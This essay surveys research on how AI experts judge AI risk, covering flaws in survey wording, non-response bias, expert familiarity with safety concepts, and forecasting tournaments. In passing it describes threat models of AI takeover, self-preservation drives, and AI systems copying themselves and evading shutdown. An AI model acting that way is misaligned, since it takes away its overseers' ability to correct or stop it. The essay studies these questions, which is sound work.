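Reports sometimes describe a different question from the one respondents answered. In the first wave of LEAP, its panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked them in this 2025 survey what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The original version of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* instead reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

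Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that he will win the election. Similarly, a panelist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it comes and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" mistakenly, would answer 25%. Their answers are nearly identical, though one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it none.

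The institute chose this format so that it could score the predictions and reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities. By December 2025 the institute had changed the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

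Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists who expected less had no lower option. That might have made faster progress seem normal. Murphy replied that panelists could choose "slow" as the best match for anything below it, and that some of them thought AI had already reached that level. The institute would need to test other scenarios to learn whether these influenced the answers.

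### Who declines, and why

Even a perfectly worded question gives a misleading result if the people who answer it differ in opinion from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, may be an example. He declined to take part in the 2023 ESPAI after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

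Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The question on five possible outcomes does assume that HLMI will exist, but a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible could have answered 0% to the extinction questions, and the medians for those were no lower. Van Erven's doubt that most people who fill in such a survey do a careful risk analysis is harder to answer.

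O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach. They write that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The point about privileged access is fair, and Grace herself says the forecasts are only rough estimates. The point about division is weaker, because Grace and colleagues publish the full spread of answers, which is very wide and is lost only when someone quotes the median alone.

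Critics have also pointed to ESPAI's funding from Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruism. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. The UCL team also takes a position in its paper, criticising the field of AI safety for putting "speculative" risks ahead of more immediate ones. Any distrust based on the organisers' opinions should therefore apply to both surveys.

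Grace's main defence is that few people could have skipped the survey over its questions on extinction, because the invitation didn't mention risk. Some could have guessed that it would ask about risk from the organisers' names and links to past surveys in the invitation. But when she tried different affiliations and logos in 2022, she saw no systematic difference in replies. AI Impacts also offered everyone $50, which should attract people whatever they think about AI. It had first run a trial in which people offered payment were substantially more likely to respond.

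Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit on seeing the word "extinction". Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, the median answer would still be 5%. The 2022 completion rate is much less reassuring, because only 73% of respondents finished.

None of this covers people like Dietterich, who look at the questions and leave without answering any. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of those who look do this, which would be roughly 490 people in 2023. If all of them would have answered 0%, the share giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment would fall from 47% to about 40%, a noticeable change but not enough to overturn the result. A much larger group never opened the survey, and their opinions are unknown. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only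 12 used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected such research to have.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also declined, but only because she doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less email. Grace and colleagues checked this using public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. As Mitchell suspected, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person. Women were 66% as likely, and people in industry 61%. But seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. This kind of check can't show whether worried people reply more often than others of the same age, sex and employer, which is the most important possible bias.

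### Comparing the response rates

Grace and the UCL team have also argued, in effect, about whose response rate is worse. Their published rates, 15% for ESPAI and 7.6% for UCL, were calculated differently. ESPAI's rate excludes 1,607 email addresses that didn't work, and UCL's counts everyone who started the survey, including the many who gave up. The table shows both rates as a share of all the addresses on each team's mailing list.

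| | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing list | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Started (UCL) or answered something (ESPAI) | 2,778 (13.8%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| In the final sample | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Counting only completed surveys, ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times that of the UCL survey. The UCL team offered no payment and sent two reminders, while AI Impacts sent at least four. Grace criticises UCL for excluding 20% of its completed surveys. The UCL team explains that it used only surveys from respondents who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which is a reasonable ground for exclusion but makes the sample even more selective. O'Donovan and colleagues say they assume some self-selection in their results.

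The two teams also surveyed different populations. The UCL team wrote to a random selection of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online repository since 2020, rather than to recent authors at leading venues. These people included scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study it. This may explain some of the contrast between the surveys.

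### How much bias would it take?

A low response rate skews a survey if worried and unworried researchers reply at different rates, and the size of the error is easy to work out. If both groups are equally likely to reply, a 5% response rate will give much the same results as a 50% one.

Suppose a survey goes to 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 give extinction at least a 10% chance and 900 give it less. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the survey team receives 60 replies from the first group and 90 from the second. The team would then report that 40% of researchers see at least a 10% chance, when the true share is 18%. The overall response rate in this example is 13.6%, about the same as ESPAI's.

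Paul Christiano raised this threefold difference in the discussion under Grace's post, in reply to a critic who thought a 15% response rate was too low to learn much from. He thought such a large effect was implausible. The biggest differences AI Impacts had measured, such as those between junior and senior authors, were a factor of about 1.5, and he saw no reason why opinions about risk should affect who replied more than that when the invitation mentioned only AI progress. With a 1.5-fold difference, an observed 40% means a true share of 31% if worried people are more likely to reply, or 50% if they are less likely to.

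The 5% median is more sensitive to who replies than this suggests. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it less. If the more worried group were 1.4 times as likely to reply, which is within the range Christiano considers normal, the two groups would be about equal in size among all researchers. Any greater difference would push the true median below 5%.

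The median can also change for reasons other than wording. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had a median of 2%, and about 20% of the people they contacted took part. ESPAI's median was 5% both before and after that survey, so either researchers became less worried and then changed their minds again, or somewhat different groups of people answered the surveys.

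Grace has one strong reply. The median is also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about it. This makes a large bias from worried respondents improbable, though the right figure could still be 2% or 3% rather than 5%. Even with Christiano's threefold difference, nearly one researcher in five would give extinction at least a 10% chance, so non-response can't plausibly explain all of the concern.

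Paying a random group of researchers far more than $50 would give a more direct test. If many more of them replied and they were less worried, the usual sample must be biased. Grace lists this among the improvements AI Impacts could make, but it may be hard to do. She has tried offering $100, and says that if anything it lowered the response rate.

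## Do researchers who know the risk arguments worry more?

On average, researchers who know the risk arguments well worry more than researchers who don't, as they should if the arguments are sound. But the difference is small, and nobody has shown that the knowledge causes the worry.

The most direct evidence comes from Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which tested whether they knew the main ideas of AI safety and asked what they thought of them. ESPAI is much larger, but it measured familiarity only by how much thought respondents said they had given the subject.

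### What 111 experts knew

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most people on his list had published at NeurIPS, and he added around 100 PhD students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. To qualify, a person needed a year's work in machine learning or one peer-reviewed paper, so some respondents were early in their careers. The academics had a median of about five years' experience.

About two thirds of the sample were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey and which Field was attending. Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements discussed below, since each of the group's nine average scores is a multiple of one seventh.

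Each person rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the terms came from machine learning and four from AI safety. Two of the safety terms matter most for the results.

Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals. Self-preservation is one example. Another is getting more computing power, which would help both a system that proves theorems and one that sells holidays. If the prediction is right, an AI could be dangerous without having malicious goals.

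Scalable oversight means keeping control of AI systems, and judging their work, as they become more capable than the people overseeing them. An engineer can check a page of an AI's code but not a million lines, so researchers look for methods that would help, such as having other AI systems point out mistakes.

Nearly everyone in the survey knew logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Field mistakenly writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it.

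These figures are less damning than they look, because people can use or believe an idea without knowing its name. More than 40% of the same people were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Anyone who trains a neural network in the ordinary way does this. The same applies to instrumental convergence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew the term reasonably well.

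### Tools and agents

Field asked participants to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He based the statements on common objections to AI safety in Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement and the average score in each group.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
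|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
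| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

For this survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

People who expect future AIs to be tools without goals also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that the off switch will work. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. He contrasts it with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, held by people who expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two views are also linked to whether people want AGI. People who want it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and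 people who think nobody should ever build it gave the statement 1.8.

Correlations between beliefs can't establish that these are two distinct worldviews, as Field describes them. Height and weight are correlated too, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light one. Many experts may hold a mixture of the two views, and at least a fifth must, since 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that those risks are overstated. These answers are consistent, because a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than people claim.

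### Is scepticism a lack of reading?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. His main evidence is that people who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

A correlation of 0 means two things have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with their familiarity with the term. Here that share is about 5%, so people who know the term equally well still disagree nearly as much as the whole sample does. The relationship is weak by the usual standards, although Field calls it strong in his conclusion. With only about 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly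 be between −0.4 and almost zero.

The seven safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They know the term because it is part of their job, and they reject the claim that risks are overstated far more firmly than anyone else. If they scored two points higher on familiarity than everyone else, and familiarity made no difference among the rest, the full sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.15. Field doesn't report the correlation for academics or industry researchers alone, which would show how much of it the safety researchers explain.

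A second comparison shows a more striking difference, but one of its groups is small. Among the roughly 25 people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (three or four people) agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. It would also be odd if learning about scalable oversight had changed their minds, because the concept has little bearing on whether off switches work. Knowing the term may simply be a sign that someone spends time around AI safety researchers.

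The answers on self-preservation are even harder to reconcile with the idea that sceptics just haven't learned the concepts. Academics, industry researchers and safety researchers gave similar scores to this belief, which is the one closest to instrumental convergence. Most of the academics hardly knew that term, yet on average they leaned towards accepting the idea. They differed from the safety researchers much more about whether risks are overstated and whether people can turn AI off. Many academics therefore seem to accept part of the argument but reject its conclusion.

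Field did run one experiment that could have shown whether exposure to the arguments changes opinions. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy
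- for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

People then rated the statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as evidence that the worldviews are robust, and adds that people may be defensive. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, and a five-minute excerpt can't teach much about a subject.

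Some of the written comments came from people who had just read an argument and disagreed with it. One complained of authors who "extrapolate naively from a graph", and pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than physics allows. More reading about safety wouldn't obviously remove that objection, whether or not it is sound.

A sceptic could also apply Field's reasoning to the safety researchers. Field found that they knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, especially the difficult topics, so their worry might come from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work. The evidence for this is just as weak, since it comes from the same few people.

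### Researchers who have thought about it more

AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents how much thought they had given to "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The answer options ranged from "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject.

Among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median answer for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. If scepticism came from never having met the arguments, their answers should have been near zero. Some may have written 5% because they had no idea, but that would make them undecided rather than dismissive.

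Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal. This is nearly double the 5% median, but the jump probably exaggerates the difference in opinion. Hardly anyone answers exactly 9%, so a median there suggests that the group split almost evenly between answers of 5% or less and answers of 10% or more. Moving a few percent of respondents from the lower group to the higher one is enough to raise the median from 5% to 9%.

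On the broader question of HLMI's long-run effects, both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. People who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median probability to an extremely *good* outcome, 15% compared with 10%.

The same appendix also reports that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% is almost certainly an error, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% can't have a median of 5%. The overall share was 38%, so the 71% would also require that just 3% of the people who had thought a moderate amount gave such an answer.

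The most likely explanation is that the 71% was swapped with the 41% in the row above, which is about extremely good outcomes. If so, the shares are 34% for people who had thought little, about 37% for those in between and 41% for those who had thought a lot. These figures fit everything else in the paper and show a steady but slight increase in concern.

Researchers who have thought more about the topic also don't necessarily know more about it. A lifelong sceptic could choose the option "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" as honestly as a safety researcher could.

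Seniority, a rough measure of technical knowledge, made little difference to researchers' concern. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 62% of those with at least 100 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000. Concern fell a little more with time in the field, to 54% after five years, 51% after ten and 48% after twenty.

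The most experienced researchers may have learned from earlier waves of hype that predictions about AI tend to disappoint. They may also have formed their opinions when AI was much weaker. Even so, about half of those with two decades in the field gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, so deep experience of AI doesn't remove the worry.

### Why knowledge and worry might go together

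The simplest explanation of the link, and the one Field favours, is that learning the arguments makes people worry. This should happen if the arguments are good, and could also happen if they are bad but persuasive. If this explanation is right, researchers who learn the material for an unrelated reason, such as a compulsory course, should end up more worried than colleagues who don't.

Worry might instead lead people to read about the risk arguments. Someone alarmed by a new AI system may look for explanations and learn the terms along the way. Someone who reads one article and decides that it's nonsense may never learn what scalable oversight is, and so appears in the survey as a sceptic who doesn't know the literature, although the scepticism came first. Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, since people may think a lot about AI's impacts because they are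 already concerned. If this explanation is right, a survey that followed the same people for years would find that worry usually came before knowledge, and a compulsory course on the arguments would change few minds.

Or a third factor, such as a person's job, might produce both the knowledge and the worry. Someone who joins a safety organisation picks up its vocabulary, along with worried colleagues and a salary that depends on the problem being serious. An engineer who builds recommendation systems for a shop gets none of these. If this explanation is right, the link between knowledge and worry should mostly disappear among researchers with the same kind of job and colleagues.

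Neither survey can separate these explanations, because Field measured knowledge and belief only once, and ESPAI invites a new set of authors each time.

A randomised course would give much better evidence. Researchers could recruit several hundred machine-learning specialists who know little about AI safety, pay all of them, and choose half at random for ten hours of teaching on the risk arguments. The other half would study an unrelated subject for ten hours. Worried and sceptical researchers should design the risk course together and include the best objections, because otherwise a change of opinion might only show that one-sided teaching works. The organisers should test what participants have learned instead of asking how familiar they feel with the arguments, and ask for their risk estimates before the course, just after it and a year later.

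If the people randomly assigned to the risk course became more worried than the others, learning must have contributed. If they mastered the material and their estimates stayed the same, the link between knowledge and worry probably comes from worried people reading more or from the jobs people take. Surveying people before and after they change jobs would help distinguish these two explanations. The organisers could also test the sceptics' version by teaching safety researchers more about how current systems work and seeing whether they become less worried.

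To reliably detect a shift of 0.3 points on Field's five-point scale, the study would need about 250 people in each half, more than ten times as many as read each of his excerpts.

### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

Inside knowledge of a technology may affect how certain people are more than how worried they are. MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, argued in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology doesn't simply rise with closeness to it. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions had gone into them. People one step away, who were committed to the missiles but hadn't done the testing, trusted the figures more. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons also had doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology is therefore high at both ends and dips in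 the middle, which gives the trough its name.

MacKenzie offered this as a rough pattern that several studies suggested. Each camp in the AI dispute can easily place the other in the trough. Sceptical engineers can say that people who write about risk trust graphs of AI progress because they've never had to make a model work. Worried researchers at AI companies can say that professors who only use finished models are too confident that people can control them.

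The trough also doesn't predict who should worry more. Doubts about whether AI will ever be very capable would lower someone's p(doom), while doubts about whether anyone can control AI would raise it.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude from their UCL survey that there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology", but they publish no result that shows this. They asked how much each person's job involves AI, and 75% answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and about 5% "slightly". The question is at best an indirect measure of closeness, and the paper doesn't compare the opinions of these groups.

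Their survey shows that researchers have many different worries, but a group can disagree without its members being uncertain. For example, half of all researchers could be sure that AI will kill everyone while the other half are sure that it won't.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. People can be quite sure of a mixed opinion like this.

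The one figure in the UCL paper that comes close to measuring uncertainty, however, suggests that researchers are less uncertain than the public. When asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on public text and images, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in a separate poll. This doesn't refute MacKenzie, who expected outsiders to be uncertain too. Testing MacKenzie's trough would require comparing the people who build AI with committed users, such as executives who have staked their companies on it, but the UCL team surveyed only researchers.

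ESPAI's question about the effects of HLMI would suit such a comparison, because someone who spreads the 100 points widely is less certain than someone who puts 95 of them on one outcome. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the executives should spread their points less widely than the researchers who train the models.

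## What do opposed experts disagree about, and does argument move them?

People who know the arguments about long-run risk still disagree, so unfamiliarity with them can't fully explain the disagreement. They differ over whether anyone will soon build AI far more capable than people, whether such a system would have goals that conflict with human survival, and whether people would notice and fix the problem in time.

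### Four positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people will lose control of advanced AI by default. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing goals into it, so the goals it ends up with may match the intended ones only in situations like those it met in training. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, but humans went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have no reason to leave people the resources they live on, and nobody would get a second attempt.

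Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with ordinary software. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs, from a podcast interview, his argument that guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more while it rewrites itself.

Hinton, Bengio and Paul Christiano think catastrophe is less likely than not, but likely enough to be alarming. Hinton puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and points out that there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio worries most about systems that pursue goals of their own, and in 2025 he founded LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts without acting. He has said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% chance of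 an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. People often quote the 46% as his p(doom), but more than half of it comes from causes other than takeover.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread and be governed like other powerful technologies. They argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and then people and institutions have to reorganise their work, which took factories decades with electric power. They think this leaves time to find failures and write rules, and that people can control a system without perfecting its goals, by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

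LeCun doubts that present methods will produce such systems. He argues that large language models, which learn mostly from text, lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan in it, so researchers will need a different design. That design would not worry him much either. In the 2024 interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he predicted that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that it will block these attempts like a spam filter. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

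Some of these positions are compatible. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that businesses will adopt AI slowly, and also with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be deadly if a laboratory built one. Similarly, LeCun could be right about language models but wrong about how safe their successors will be.

### The engineering and philosophical approaches

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered an explanation for this kind of disagreement in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*. He contrasted an engineering approach to the safety of future systems with a philosophical one. The engineering approach is to start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but getting worse. The philosophical approach is to start from very advanced systems and work out what they would be like, using thought experiments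 that would be absurd if applied to current products. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible.

Engineers and philosophers can agree that a problem exists and still disagree about how serious it is. An engineer may worry about AI with the wrong objectives after seeing a recommendation system promote outrage because outrage gets clicks. A philosopher may worry because nearly any objective seems to end badly if a sufficiently capable system pursues it. The engineer expects a problem that people will have to keep patching, while the philosopher expects one that could kill everyone. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers thought the philosophers were confused and ungrounded, and committed philosophers thought most engineering work was irrelevant.

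Steinhardt came from the engineering side, but concluded that most machine-learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach. He argued from the kind of evidence engineers use. In many fields, a large enough change in quantity produces a change in kind. For example, enough uranium packed together starts a chain reaction that a small lump would not. AI systems had already gained abilities this way as they grew, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt. He concluded that engineers should expect more surprises, and that extrapolating from current systems is a poor way to anticipate them. He still saw value in experiments, because he thought findings about current systems often carry over to later ones further than people expect.

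Steinhardt's contrast between engineers and philosophers is the clearest version of the claim that researchers' views reflect a narrow perspective, and it applies to both sides. An engineer may miss a danger that no existing system displays, and a philosopher may reason carefully about an imaginary system that has little in common with the ones people eventually build, though either can still be right despite a narrow method. The contrast resembles Field's "tool" and "agent" clusters, but it concerns methods of reasoning rather than beliefs about AI.

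### A tournament designed to change minds

To test whether argument can bring the two sides closer to agreement, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on various threats to humanity, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

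The institute rewarded careful forecasts and arguments that persuaded others. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so it also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, which gave them a reason to understand views they didn't share.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups' estimates hardly converged over months of argument.

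Superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Someone could therefore agree with the experts about the next decade and still think their extinction estimate was eight times too high.

Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was not enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant complained that they had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next study to address these reasonable objections.

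### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 people concerned about AI (safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well).

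Rosenberg and colleagues gave the sceptics background reading on the case for worry and arranged question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

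The participants were estimating the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The narrow definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent rule of machines, which the usual definition of long-run risk would include. One concerned participant's estimate fell during the project because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover.

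| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Events outside the debate accounted for part of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

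Misunderstanding does not explain the result either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the summaries closely matched what the other side had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard and gave little weight to a theory without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody had solved alignment and that competition would make companies careless. Some people did complain that their opponents had misunderstood them, and it is possible to list an argument without understanding it well. But the sceptics had spent 80 hours on the case for worry, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain their view.

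The groups also agreed about more than readers might infer from their estimates. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). Both saw a substantial chance (30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned) that AI would have some very bad effect in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing. But the concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

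Much of the dispute is therefore about how long people will have. The sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that machines can't do, slow progress in robotics, and companies or governments that decide not to deploy what they have built. If they are right, people will have many chances to learn from small failures.

### What evidence would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and developed the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how likely catastrophe would have to be if it didn't. The table gives the median answers for six of the questions.

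| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
| AI in a major field becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 32% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
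| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% / 24% |

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. In one typical pair, a sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening their disagreement. If evaluators did not find them by the end of 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both thought this second outcome more likely.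 On average, they could expect the answer to narrow their gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one point, or roughly 5%.

The figure is so small partly because of arithmetic. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to push their estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they should change it now. So a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptic must therefore think any event that would raise the estimate that much is unlikely.

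The 5% is the expected effect of one question, so evidence before 2030 could close more of the gap than that. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. A dramatic event could also have a much larger effect than the average. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, for example, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

Some events would push the groups further apart. Whether well-known alignment researchers become less worried mattered greatly to the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it wouldn't affect their estimate at all. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in those people's judgement than tribalism, since trusted people who have changed their minds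 by then have probably seen something important.

Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. One was the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant thought this 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

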